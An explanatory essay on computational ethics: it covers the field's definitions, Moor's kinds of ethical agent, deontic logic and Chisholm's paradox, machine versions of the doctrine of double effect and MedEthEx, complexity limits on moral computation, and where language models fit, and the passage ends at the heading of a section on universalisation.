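# Computational ethics and why it matters more as AI systems gain influence

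## What computational ethics is

Computational ethics is the study of moral norms and moral judgement in terms precise enough for a program to represent, apply or test. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists work in the field. Some want to build AI systems that act acceptably. Others want to understand how people tell right from wrong, and use programs to state their theories exactly.

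A thought experiment about a train shows why computational ethics is needed. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) imagined a driverless train out of control, with five railway workers on one track and a child on the other, and asked whether the control system should take account of who is on each track. Sensors can detect how many people are on each track, how fast the train is going and whether the brakes still work, but they can't determine whether five lives outweigh one, or whether it matters that the one is a child. The software can't avoid the choice, because leaving the points alone also sends the train down one of the tracks.

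Whoever writes that software has to choose a norm, represent it in the program, and check how the program applies it. The norm might be "save the greater number" or "never steer towards someone who was not already in danger", and these two lead to opposite choices if the train is already heading for the five.

Representing the norm is harder than it sounds. "The greater number" could refer to certain deaths only, or to every possible death multiplied by its probability. The program must also handle uncertain cases, such as a 60 per cent chance that a shape on the camera image of the line is a person. Allen and colleagues also ask, as engineers do of any constraint, whether the program must never violate the norm (a hard constraint) or may stretch it in pursuit of other goals (a soft one). Philosophers draw much the same distinction between absolute duties and prima facie duties, which a stronger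 duty can override.

Checking how a machine behaves is a separate job because its designers will have considered only a few situations. Different teams build the parts of a complex machine, and sometimes nobody fully understands how the whole will respond to new inputs.

### The definition, and a dispute over the name

The broadest definition comes from *Computational ethics* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022), a paper by 20 researchers in philosophy, psychology, economics, law and computer science. It sets the field two goals: to inform the engineering of ethical AI systems, and to characterise human moral judgement and decision-making in computational terms. Work belongs to the field if it states ethics in algorithmic terms or uses such a statement for either goal. The paper defines "algorithmic" broadly, so a set of rules, a formula or a model that learns from data can all qualify, as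 long as a specific input yields a precise output.

Awad and colleagues model computational ethics on David Marr's study of vision. Marr, a neuroscientist, treated seeing as a process that turns one kind of information into another, and tried to describe that process precisely enough to express it mathematically. They credit his approach with helping engineers build machines that classify objects and detect street signs, and helping psychologists explain human sight more precisely, with work in each field informing the other. Psychologists can now describe parts of human sight as Bayesian inference (the updating of probabilities on evidence).

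They hope for the same exchange in ethics, and hospital triage is one of their examples. When an epidemic leaves too few ventilators, most guidelines recommend that the hospital appoint triage officers, clinicians who are not treating any of the patients involved, to decide who gets one. Even detailed policies leave these officers some discretion, so their decisions may rest on unstated principles that differ between clinicians. Running a machine-learning algorithm on records of past decisions could reveal factors that no written policy mentions. Ethicists and clinicians, with public input, would then have to decide whether each factor is a sound criterion or a bias. Anyone who tried to program a triage system would also have to choose a specific answer wherever the policy is vague.

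The analogy with vision is imperfect, though, because anyone can look at a stop sign to see whether a program misread it, but nobody can check a moral verdict that way. Awad and colleagues instead propose that researchers adjust formal principles and measured intuitions against each other until they agree, a procedure they call computational reflective equilibrium. This check is weaker, since principles and intuitions could agree and both be mistaken.

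Segun (2020), in *From machine ethics to computational ethics*, defines the field much more narrowly. He uses "machine ethics" for the largely theoretical inquiry into how machines should make ethical decisions and whether they could be moral agents, and "computational ethics" for the practical work of codifying ethics by writing and testing algorithms. One of his examples is the principle that right acts are those that cause the least harm. Machine ethicists can debate whether that principle suits a machine, but a computational ethicist has to define "least harm" precisely enough for a system to compute it.

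Most writers do not make this distinction. Allen and colleagues list computational ethics as another name for machine ethics, and Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, treats both as labels for one subject and says he prefers neither. Segun grants that this is common usage. Past work in the field does not clearly follow his distinction either. The papers at a 2005 symposium on machine ethics already included a neural network for evaluating ethical decisions, which by his standard was computational ethics. Segun also quotes a third usage, from Ruvinsky (2007), for whom computational ethics meant simulating societies of artificial agents that follow different ethical principles and observing the results.

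The choice of definition mostly affects whether psychology counts as part of the field. A formal model that predicts when people will find it acceptable to break a rule, but is never built into a machine, is central to the field as Awad and colleagues define it. It falls outside the field under Segun's narrower definition, and for anyone who treats computational ethics as another name for machine ethics. The choice also affects what counts as success, since an accurate prediction of human judgement is a result under the wide definition but at best an input to further work under the narrow one. The wide definition is more useful because anyone who trains a system on human judgements needs to know what those judgements depend on. Under it, machine ethics is the part of the field that studies how machines can make ethical decisions.

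### Neighbouring fields

Computational ethics is one of several fields that deal with computers and morality, and the runaway train helps show how they differ. Computer ethics concerns what people do with computers, including privacy, property and professional conduct. One of its questions would be whether the rail company may sell its passengers' travel records. AI ethics covers all work on AI and ethics, including fairness, transparency and accountability, and one of its questions is who should answer for a death that the automated train causes. Computational ethics is a part of AI ethics. Its questions are which track the controller should select when both are occupied, and how to state the reason so that a program can act on it. The *machine ethics* page of PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, makes similar distinctions, with separate categories for the ethics of AI, robot ethics,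 algorithmic fairness and computer ethics.

AI alignment, the field closest to computational ethics, is the work of getting a system to do what its designers or users intend. In the train example, alignment researchers would ask whether the controller pursues its designers' objective or some proxy such as punctuality. According to Neuman (2025), in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, alignment research typically asks whether models comply with specified norms, which leaves open how they identify moral considerations and weigh them against one another. If a rail company intended its trains to run on time whatever the danger to track workers, a perfectly aligned controller would carry out that intention, and the moral problem would remain. The two fields do share methods. Awad and colleagues count inverse reinforcement learning, an alignment technique that infers goals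 from observed behaviour, among the ways of handling conflicts between values.

### What people ought to do, and what they think they ought to do

Normative ethics is the study of what is right or wrong. Descriptive ethics is the study of what people believe to be right or wrong and how they reach those judgements. A survey can show what people believe, but it can't by itself establish whether those beliefs are correct.

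Ethical principles and public opinion conflicted over self-driving cars. In 2016 Germany set up a commission to decide which ethical principles should govern autonomous vehicles, including when a car can save one person only at the expense of another. The commission prohibited any use of the victims' ages. Yet Awad and colleagues recount that when researchers surveyed the public, people were typically willing to spare the young over the old. A programmer would have to ignore age to follow the commission but include it to follow the surveys. More polling would not show which is right, though a strong enough public reaction might make the commission's rule hard to keep in force.

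### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid methods

Builders of ethical machines can derive a norm in two basic ways. In a top-down method, they encode a stated principle. Segun's example is Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being. In a bottom-up method, they start from examples. For the train, they would collect many people's verdicts on many imagined track layouts and train a model to predict them, without writing down a rule.

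Neither principles nor learning is reliable alone. Allen and colleagues complain that the principles philosophers propose often lead to incompatible recommendations, or none, and that some look impossible to compute because the consequences of an action have no natural end. They also question how well machines could learn morality from experience as children do, given how often that process fails in humans. Awad and colleagues add that when a situation has no close precedent among human judgements, matching past patterns gives little guidance, and the system needs something like a principle to reason from.

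A hybrid method combines the two. One of the 2005 symposium papers described a learning model for informed consent, built on prima facie duties. The same general scheme applies easily to the train case. Designers would fix the list of duties in advance (prevent deaths, do not redirect harm onto bystanders), and the program would learn from judged cases which duty should take priority when they conflict.

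### Four kinds of ethical agent

A separate question is what a machine does with ethics once it is running. Most of the literature uses vocabulary from James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College. His 2006 paper, *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics*, distinguished four kinds of agent, which his later essays illustrate.

| Kind | What marks it out | Example |
|---|---|---|
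| Ethical-impact agent | Its actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them | A digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers built ethical considerations, usually safety or security, into it | A cash machine that pays out the right sum and limits daily withdrawals |
| Explicit ethical agent | It identifies ethical information in varied situations and works out what to do, including when principles conflict | Asimov's robots, which consult their laws before acting |
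| Full ethical agent | It makes ethical judgements and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will | A normal adult human |

Moor wanted research to concentrate on explicit agents. He thought full agents were too high an aim, at least for now, and implicit agents too low. Borrowing a phrase from Kant's ethics, he said that an explicit agent acts *from* ethics, while an implicit agent such as a cash machine merely acts in accordance with it. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) points out that because an explicit agent is not a full moral agent, the people who develop or deploy it have a duty to make sure its reasoning is ethical, and they need some way to verify that reasoning.

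The scheme is popular but rather loose. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of systems that researchers had built, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2020) object that it allows no technical distinctions and that Moor never defines a moral agent. They prefer the term "ethical machine" for anything that implements an ethical theory. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, goes further, arguing that the weaker kinds are not agents at all.

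Writers also disagree about how Moor's kinds of agent relate to the ways of building them. According to *Immune Moral Models?* (2021), top-down design produces implicit agents, because the designers guarantee good behaviour in advance, while bottom-up design produces explicit ones, which could act unethically if they had good reason to. This seems a mistake, or at least an unhelpful definition, because how a norm gets into a machine is a separate question from whether the machine reasons with it. A top-down program that derives its verdicts from a hand-written principle is about as explicit as a program can be. Moor allowed that an explicit agent could be made in several ways, including programming a script, training a neural network and evolving the agent with a genetic algorithm.

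### Where a language model falls

Moor wrote before today's language models existed, and they don't fit into just one of his categories. They are ethical-impact agents, and they are also implicit ethical agents to the extent that their developers train them to decline dangerous requests. Whether they are explicit ethical agents is harder to decide, and the answer depends largely on a small difference between two of Moor's texts.

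In 2007 Moor wrote that an explicit agent "will have, or at least act as if it had", general principles that it adjusts to the situation. He added that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree. Two years later, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, he restated this description without the "as if" or the remark about degree.

Language models easily qualify under the looser wording. Neuman asked eight models, each from a different company, direct questions about ethical principles and gave them five classic moral dilemmas. Their judgements broadly converged, and their answers typically cited harm, fairness and the particulars of the context, as would be expected from a system with general principles.

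The stricter wording requires evidence about what happens inside the model, and some exists. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work that used a simple linear method to decode moral foundations (the basic categories of moral concern, such as care and fairness, that some psychologists propose) from a model's internal activations. But it also cites contrary findings that models endorse abstract principles that don't match their verdicts on concrete cases, and that their justifications shift with the apparent identity of the person asking. Decoding is weak evidence in any case, because a network can contain information that doesn't affect its answer. A better test would be to alter the internal representation and see whether the verdict changes as the principle predicts.

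Moor hoped to settle such questions by asking machines for their justifications, which he thought was the most convincing way to assess them. That was reasonable for a program in 2007, because a good justification would have been hard to produce without good reasoning. But language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, including moral arguments. They can produce fluent accounts of their apparent reasoning, and Neuman warns that they may also describe themselves in socially desirable ways. A persuasive justification is therefore weaker evidence of good reasoning now than it would have been in 2007.

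Language models are probably best classed as implicit agents that act like explicit ones across a wide range of situations. How close they come to being explicit agents in the strict sense likely depends on the task. A model that is given a written principle and applies it to a case step by step comes closer than one that gives only a verdict. Full agency would require consciousness and free will, and Moor thought research could go ahead without settling whether machines can have either.

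### How the field developed

Asimov's stories made the idea of a robot with built-in morals familiar long before anyone could try it. Segun credits the term "machine ethics" to Mitchell Waldrop, whose 1987 article "A Question of Responsibility" called for a theory of the subject. Peter Danielson followed in the early 1990s with what he called virtuous robots for virtual games. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser discussed a Moral Turing Test, in which a judge reads paired descriptions of what a human and a machine did in morally significant situations. The machine fails if the judge identifies it more often than chance. They recognized that being indistinguishable from humans might be too low a standard.

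The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a symposium on machine ethics in 2005. Besides the neural network and the informed-consent model, the work presented there included a mechanised deontic logic (a logic of obligation and permission) and a tool for analysing rules through cases. The following year *IEEE Intelligent Systems* published both Moor's four kinds and the article by Allen and colleagues, who argued that machines would need their own ethical subroutines as they became more autonomous. Wallach and Allen developed this argument at book length in *Moral Machines* (2009).

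Progress on actual machines was slow. In 2014, the roboticist Alan Winfield's group demonstrated a "minimally ethical" robot facing a dilemma. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Winfield counted only a handful of proof-of-concept explicit agents, none of them in any sense better than humans at moral reasoning, and saw a huge gap between these and full agents. When Awad and colleagues published their framework in 2022, they objected instead that work on AI ethics had drawn on philosophy, law, economics and computer science but had mostly left out the science of how people make moral decisions.

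Language models then changed researchers' daily work. Earlier researchers had to supply every moral concept their machines used, usually for one narrow domain. A trained language model can discuss almost any moral question, so researchers now spend much of their effort finding out what it has learned. *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) reports the first version of the Moral Turing Test built around a language model. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) interprets earlier studies as showing that models lack a consistent moral orientation across scenarios. This is compatible with the agreement Neuman found, since models can give similar answers to famous dilemmas while each is inconsistent on less familiar ones. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar question the tests themselves, which focus on whether a model's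 verdicts match human ones and may miss the reasoning that real use requires.

The theory has also developed since 2006, when Allen and colleagues used the phrase "bounded morality" for a machine that behaves inoffensively as long as every situation fits the constraints its designers foresaw. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, give the phrase a new sense, modelled on Herbert Simon's bounded rationality, the idea that real decision-makers have limited time and computing power. They measure a moral problem by its breadth (how many entities count morally) and its depth (how much inference it takes to evaluate their interactions). An agent with limited resources has to trade one for the other, and on this view utilitarianism and its rivals are strategies that are efficient under different demands. Many moral philosophers would dispute that last claim. A theory can require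 little computation in some situation and still give the wrong verdict there, and utilitarians and their opponents took themselves to be arguing about which theory is correct.

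## Turning moral principles into rules a program can apply

A designer working top-down starts from a principle already stated in English, such as "You ought to help your neighbours." This is clear enough for a person, but a program also needs rules that specify what follows from the principle, what happens when it clashes with another duty, and what to do once someone has broken it. The oldest formal tool for writing such rules is deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, which the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright introduced in 1951.

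### Obligation as an operator

Standard deontic logic adds one operator, O, to ordinary logic. O(A) means that A is obligatory. A is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory, so F(A) is short for O(not A). A is permitted if its opposite is not obligatory, so P(A) is short for not O(not A).

To give these formulas a meaning, logicians imagine every way the world could go and mark the ideal ones, in which everybody does everything they should. O(A) is then true if A holds in all the ideal worlds. P(A) is true if A holds in at least one of them, and F(A) if it holds in none. Two axioms do most of the work:

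- **Distribution:** if O(if A then B) and O(A), then O(B).
- **No conflict:** if O(A), then not O(not A). Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

Suppose a train's controller ought to brake, and it ought to be the case that if it brakes, it sounds the horn. By distribution, it ought to sound the horn. A theorem prover (a program that searches for proofs) can chain thousands of such steps. The researchers who presented a mechanised deontic logic at the 2005 symposium hoped to use it to prove that a robot would take only permissible actions and perform every obligatory one.

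### Chisholm's paradox

In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm described an everyday situation that standard deontic logic can't represent. Your neighbours need help, and you ought to go. If you go, you ought to tell them you are coming. If you don't go, you ought not to tell them you are coming, because they would wait for you instead of asking someone else. And you don't go. All of this could easily be true at once, but the logic turns it into a contradiction:

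1. O(go). *Premise.*
2. O(if go, then tell). *Premise.*
3. If not go, then O(not tell). *Premise.*
4. Not go. *Premise.*
5. O(tell). *From 1 and 2, by distribution.*
6. O(not tell). *From 3 and 4, by ordinary logic.*
7. Not O(not tell). *From 5, by the no-conflict axiom.*
8. Contradiction. *From 6 and 7.*

A contradiction makes a program's conclusions useless, because in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. The prover could then derive any obligation, including that you ought to burn down your neighbours' house.

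The translation is an obvious possible cause of the problem, because the operator O covers the whole conditional in line 2 but only the second half in line 3. Giving both lines the same form makes one of the four statements follow from another, though in English they are independent. If line 2 becomes "if go, then O(tell)", it follows from line 4, because you aren't going and ordinary logic counts an "if" sentence as true whenever its first half is false. ("If you go, you ought to keep quiet" would follow just as well.) If line 3 instead becomes "O(if not go, then not tell)", it follows from O(go) alone, since you go in every ideal world, and it no longer yields any duty to keep quiet.

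Ideal worlds contain no failures, so they are a poor guide to what someone should do after failing. Machines will need such guidance constantly. For example, a train that has passed a red signal ought to brake and warn other trains, although ideally it would never have passed the signal.

One repair is to make obligation conditional from the start, so that O(B | A) means B is obligatory given A. The designer ranks worlds from better to worse instead of marking each as ideal or not, and O(B | A) is true if B holds in the best of the worlds where A holds. In Chisholm's case, the best worlds are those where you go and say you're coming. Worlds where you stay at home and say nothing rank second, and worlds where you go without saying so, or say you're coming and stay at home, rank below both. On this ranking, O(go), O(tell | go) and O(not tell | not go) are all true, and they are consistent with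 your staying at home.

The drawback is that the program can't combine "given that you don't go, you ought to keep quiet" with "you don't go" to conclude unconditionally that you ought to keep quiet. If the designer allows that inference and also lets the program combine "you ought to go" with "given that you go, you ought to tell" to conclude "you ought to tell", the contradiction returns, and you ought both to tell and to keep quiet. So the program needs a further rule about when a fact counts as settled. It probably shouldn't treat your staying at home as settled at noon, when you could still catch the bus, but it should by evening.

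Another repair uses defeasible rules, which hold unless a stronger rule overrides them. The more specific rule "if you aren't going, keep quiet" overrides "tell them you are coming", and the program withdraws its earlier conclusion. The designer has to rank the rules by priority. They also have to avoid treating your failure to go as an exception that cancels the duty to go, because you broke that duty and may owe your neighbours an apology.

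Defeasible rules can be computed efficiently, but only in a restricted language. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, describes an efficient defeasible deontic logic whose vocabulary is limited to simple statements, their negations, and obligations and permissions attached to those. It can express "every passenger who is in danger" only by listing the passengers.

Even without Chisholm's case, the no-conflict axiom would be disputed. If you carelessly promise to meet two people in different cities tonight, standard deontic logic can't represent both promises as binding. A designer who thinks duties really do conflict needs another way to reach a verdict.

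### Double effect as a checklist

The doctrine of double effect applies to acts that do both good and harm. It allows an agent to cause some harms as side effects even when it would be wrong to cause them as a means to the good. According to *Strength Factors* (2017), a paper on a related logic, both laypeople and experts have been found to use the doctrine in moral dilemmas, and it has a central role in many legal systems.

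Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, turned the doctrine into conditions that a theorem prover can check. The main ones are:

1. The act is not forbidden in itself.
2. Its good effects outweigh its bad effects by more than some fixed amount.
3. The agent intends the good effects and none of the bad ones.
4. No bad effect is a means to a good one.

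Ordinary logic handles intention poorly because it lets you swap one description of a thing for another. A surgeon may intend to operate on the patient in bed four without intending to operate on the hospital's biggest donor, if she doesn't know they are the same person. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord therefore use the deontic cognitive event calculus, which has separate operators for an agent's beliefs, intentions and obligations. It is built on an event calculus, which tracks when events happen and what they change. Earlier versions modelled the false-belief task (a psychological test of whether someone understands that others can be mistaken) and akrasia, or giving in to temptation against one's own principles.

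HERA, a system that Felix Lindner and colleagues presented in 2017, applies the doctrine with a simpler method. The user writes a small causal model with yes-or-no variables for actions and consequences, and specifies how they depend on each other, how good or bad each one is, and which ones the agent intends. To find out whether a harm is a means, the program can check whether the good effect would still have occurred without the harm. HERA can also apply a utilitarian principle to the same model, so a user can see where the two principles give different results.

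The standard test is a pair of trolley cases. In one, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and the agent can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In the other, the agent can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path.

| Condition | Diverting the trolley | Pushing the man |
|---|---|---|
| Act not forbidden in itself | Met: the agent pulls a lever | Depends on whether the designer lists pushing people as forbidden |
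| Good outweighs bad | Met: five live, one dies | Met: five live, one dies |
| No harm intended | Met: the plan works whether or not anyone is on the side track | Not met: the plan is for the trolley to hit the man |
| Harm not a means | Met: take away the death and the five still live | Not met: take away the collision and the five die |
| Verdict | Permissible | Impermissible |

The numbers of lives are identical in the two cases, so counting them would lead to the same verdict in both. Applying the causal conditions leads to different verdicts, which match those of most people.

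But the result for pushing depends on how finely the designer describes the harm. The trolley stops because the man's body blocks it, not because he dies. Suppose the model has separate variables for "the man blocks the trolley" and "the man dies". The five would still live if only the death were removed, so the program classes his death as a side effect and permits the push. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and they have never agreed on how closely two events must be connected before an agent who intends one counts as intending the other. HERA will apply the doctrine correctly to either model, but whoever writes the model has to make the moral judgement about which one is right.

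The richer logic is also hard to automate. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, explain that a theorem prover has to meet different requirements for logics of ethics than for, say, logics for reasoning about time. They sketch an algorithm that helps with part of the theorem proving for a fragment of the language.

### Scoring duties: MedEthEx

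Double effect is a test of whether one act is permissible, but it doesn't help a nurse who has to choose between respecting a patient's wishes and protecting the patient's health. Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, wanted a program that could weigh such duties against each other.

The Andersons' earlier program, Jeremy, named after the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham, multiplied the intensity of each person's pleasure or displeasure (from −2 to 2) by its duration and probability, added up the results for everyone affected, and recommended the action with the highest total. A treatment that is certain to cause mild pain for two days scores −1 × 2 × 1 = −2. Leaving the patient untreated, with a 30 per cent chance of severe pain for five days, scores −2 × 5 × 0.3 = −3, so Jeremy would recommend the treatment. The Andersons thought this was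 a good start, but it allows a program to sacrifice one person's rights for a higher total.

MedEthEx, which they developed with Chris Armen, started instead from prima facie duties. It used three principles from medical ethics: respect the patient's autonomy, do no harm (nonmaleficence), and promote the patient's welfare (beneficence). It covered only one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult has refused a treatment that a health worker recommends, and the worker can either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

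Imagine a patient who refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an infection likely to kill him. He refuses out of an irrational fear of medicines, so his decision is not fully autonomous. Each duty gets a whole number from −2 (seriously violated) to +2 (fully satisfied), and a reasonable scoring would be:

| Duty | Try again | Accept the refusal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 |
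| Nonmaleficence | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| Beneficence | +2 | −2 | +4 |

The program still needs a rule that turns these differences into a decision. The Andersons got one by inductive logic programming, which searches for a general logical rule that covers all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The rule it found was to try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any harm or sacrifice a great deal of benefit, and otherwise to accept the refusal.

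The worker should therefore try again with the frightened patient. If the patient instead understands his situation and refuses for considered reasons, accepting his refusal scores +2 on autonomy. Under the rule, the worker should then accept it, even though the patient will probably die. Adding up the scores would still favour trying again, with a total of 3 against −2 for accepting. The program had learned that a fully autonomous refusal should be accepted whatever the other scores, which is roughly the position in medical ethics.

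With two levels of autonomy, three of harm and three of lost benefit, the dilemma has only 18 possible versions. The Andersons trained the program on four of them and reported that the rule it learned gave the right answer on the other 14. They took the answers they counted as right from a 1989 discussion by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and assumed that bioethicists in general would agree.

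The score of 14 out of 14 is due more to the set-up than to the learning. Fourteen cases with two possible answers each allow 2^14 = 16,384 sets of verdicts, all compatible with the four training cases. The program found a sensible set because its designers had told it which three duties matter and had limited it to rules that compare differences in their scores. Those choices might well be right for this dilemma, but they mean that most of the moral knowledge was in the program before it received any examples. More is added whenever someone decides that a particular refusal scores +1 for autonomy instead of +2.

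The Andersons later built GenEth, which extends the method to other domains. An ethicist enters cases and verdicts, and the program generalises from them and prompts the ethicist for more cases when they conflict.

### How much computation morality takes

MedEthEx compares two actions, and each trolley case offers a choice between one action and doing nothing. Real decisions often have many interacting parts. Stenseke analyzes how quickly the computation required grows as a moral problem gets bigger.

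Suppose a health department has a list of measures against an epidemic and wants the best combination. Because the measures affect each other, it can't score each one separately and adopt all the good ones. Closing schools slows infection, and so does adding nursing shifts, but closed schools keep nurses at home with their children. In the worst case, the department has to evaluate every combination. Each measure is either in or out, so n measures give 2^n combinations, or 2^n − 1 if it leaves out doing nothing. Three measures give 7 combinations. Thirty give 1,073,741,823, which would take about 34 years to evaluate at one per second. Stenseke illustrates these numbers with choosing ingredients at a salad bar. If the order of the measures also matters, the count grows even faster. Four measures give 15 unordered combinations but 64 ordered plans.

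Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as n or n², and intractable if the number grows exponentially, as it does here. Every extra measure doubles the work, so a computer twice as fast can handle only one more measure in the same time. Undecidable problems are worse than intractable ones, because no algorithm can give the right answer in every case, however long it runs.

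Stenseke collects results of this kind for machines that predict consequences, follow rules or learn from experience.

| Task | How hard it is |
|---|---|
| **Consequences** | |
| Pick the best single action when the outcomes are known | Tractable |
| Pick the best plan of at most two actions | Tractable |
| Pick the best plan of any length | Intractable |
| Calculate exact probabilities in a network of causes | Intractable in general, and so is approximating them |
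| Plan without a time limit in a world the agent sees only in part | Undecidable |
| **Rules** | |
| Check a plan against duties about the acts themselves | Tractable |
| Find the stable pattern of behaviour that is best for everyone | Intractable |
| Reason in logics of time, knowledge and obligation | Mostly intractable, sometimes undecidable |
| **Learning** | |
| Do well on every possible learning task | Impossible |
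| Learn a rule from a limited set of candidates | A moderate number of examples is enough, but finding the rule can be intractable |

Checking a plan against rules can take less computation than judging its consequences. Lindner, of HERA, and colleagues showed in 2020 that a program can check whether a plan contains any forbidden act in time proportional to the length of the problem, whereas judging the plan by utilitarian standards is intractable. But a rule of the form "in situation X, do Y" is quick to apply only if the machine can recognise X, and if Y is right every time X occurs. "Do not harm others" might translate fairly well into collision avoidance for a car, but a classroom robot would have to account for endless things that could upset or endanger a child. A rule such as the Golden Rule, which requires a machine to work out what others could accept, also makes it consider everyone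 else's choices, which raises the intractable problems of game theory.

For learning, Stenseke gives a formula for how many judged examples are enough:

n = (1/ε) × ln(|H|/δ)

Here |H| is the number of candidate rules, ε is the error rate the designer will tolerate, and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. With a million candidate rules, a tolerated error rate of 5 per cent and a 1 per cent chance of exceeding it, about 370 examples suffice. The formula assumes that one of the candidates is correct and that future cases resemble the examples. Without assumptions of this sort, no learning method is guaranteed to succeed, because every method does badly in some possible worlds. Someone has to decide in advance what kinds of moral rule are worth considering, as the Andersons did, and Stenseke thinks that justifying this decision is harder than the computation.

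### Whether perfect moral machines are impossible

Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". If "perfect" means always finding the exactly optimal answer to every problem that a moral theory poses, he is right, at least on the standard assumption that certain hard problems have no fast solution, and no machine will ever be the ideal utilitarian of the textbooks. Nobody has proved that assumption, but almost all computer scientists accept it, and the undecidable problems don't depend on it. It is less clear how much this matters for machines that people might actually build.

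These are worst-case results, and many cases are easier. A computer that evaluates a billion combinations per second would solve the 30-measure problem in about one second, but 50 measures would take 13 days and 60 about 37 years. (Stenseke's text has 37 billion years for 60, apparently a slip.) A health department with 30 measures could search every combination if it could predict the effect of each, which is likely to be the harder part. With 60 measures, it would have to exploit some structure in the problem, such as most measures interacting with only a few others.

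Approximation also helps in many cases. Stenseke focuses on exact solutions, partly because moral theories seem to require them and partly because anyone who accepts an approximation has to say how close is close enough. He adds that some problems are hard even to approximate. In one of his examples, a kindergarten manager has fewer babysitters than children, and the unwatched children keep changing what they are doing. In general, no efficient method for this problem can guarantee a result close to the best possible.

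That is a fair challenge, but people meet it all the time. Few people think a kindergarten manager acts wrongly by failing to compute the optimal allocation of babysitters. Most moral views outside strict utilitarianism distinguish between what is best and what is permissible, and require only what is permissible. Stenseke replies, correctly, that a threshold of permissibility needs a justification too, but providing one is a task for ethics, and complexity theory does not show that it can't be done.

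The most important qualification is that people may have the same limits. If human brains do, no human is morally perfect either, and a hospital choosing between a triage program and an exhausted triage officer is choosing between two imperfect options. Stenseke accepts much of this. He says developers should aim for the best possible result with limited resources, and proposes that a moral theory meant to guide action should require only what its followers can compute. Many utilitarians would not accept that proposal as a criticism of their theory, because they regard the greatest good as the standard that makes an act right and recommend simpler rules for everyday decisions.

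Stenseke's argument from Rice's theorem is weaker than his others. The theorem implies that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property. Stenseke argues by analogy that moral language can never be decidable as long as people disagree about what moral terms mean. But disagreement doesn't imply undecidability, because two people can define "harm" differently and a program can easily apply either definition. The theorem does rule out a universal checker that could inspect any program and certify that it will never do harm. Engineers can still write particular programs in a form they can verify.

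The complexity results are most useful here, because a designer can use them to judge how much harder reasoning becomes in a more expressive language. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's calculus includes full first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some". Provability in this logic is undecidable, so a prover may run forever on a statement that has no proof. A robot that relies on a prover therefore needs a time limit and a safe default for when time runs out. HERA's yes-or-no variables avoid this problem, but they can't express as much.

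### What researchers had built by 2020

Tolmeijer and colleagues searched for all ethical machines described in enough detail to implement, and found 49 papers. One paper described two systems, so their classification by moral theory has 50 entries. Fifteen were purely deontological (based on duties or rules) and nine purely consequentialist. Twelve combined theories, of which six gave duties priority over consequences, one did the reverse, and five set no clear order of priority. Two were particularist, judging cases individually without general principles, and none used virtue ethics alone. The rest left the choice of theory to the user or did not fit the scheme.

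Most systems were top-down, and logical reasoning was the most common technique. Only about a tenth relied purely on learning. According to the survey, this is partly because rules are easier to write down than virtues and fit the traditional methods of AI. So the popularity of duty-based machines by 2020 is not much evidence that duty-based ethics is correct, or even that it suits machines best.

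Evaluation was the weakest part. Over half of the papers had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. The rest were split about equally between tests and formal proofs. The survey lists a logical proof for Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's system, a comparison with expert judgement for both MedEthEx and GenEth, and no evaluation for HERA. A proof establishes that a program follows its specification, but the specification could still be morally wrong. A comparison with experts gives some evidence about whether it is, but only for the cases the experts saw and only as far as they are right. The field had no shared benchmarks, so nobody could say which of two systems was better.

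Only 27 per cent of the systems in the survey processed their input automatically. For the others, a person still had to convert each situation into logical formulas or a list of numbers before the program could start.

A language model can automate that step by reading an English description of a case and writing out the facts in a solver's notation. The solver can then derive the verdict. It applies the same principle in the same way every time, and a person can inspect each step of the derivation. Neither is guaranteed when the verdict comes straight from a language model.

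But the solver can't check whether the language model has translated a case faithfully. To apply double effect, the model would have to list an act's effects and identify which ones the agent intends and which are means to others. If it listed the man's blocking the trolley and his death as separate effects, the solver would return a valid proof that pushing him off the footbridge is permissible. A designer could have the model translate each case several times and send the case to a person whenever the verdicts differ. That would catch random errors, but not a mistake the model makes every time.

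## Modelling how people make moral judgements

A designer who has no principle to encode can start from the judgements people already make. A computational model of moral judgement takes a description of a case and predicts how people would judge it, such as what share would call the act acceptable. Awad and colleagues complain that many theories of moral decision-making are too vague for this, because they predict only that people will choose one option more often in some circumstances than in others.

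The main test of a model of moral judgement is how well it predicts people's verdicts on cases that were not used to build it, because a list of past verdicts would reproduce those verdicts perfectly but could not predict any others. New cases may combine familiar features in new ways or contain something that no earlier case did, such as a new technology. Researchers have tried to predict judgements of new cases by modelling the reasoning behind a judgement, by estimating how much each feature of a case counts, and by training neural networks on a very large number of judged examples.

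### Universalisation

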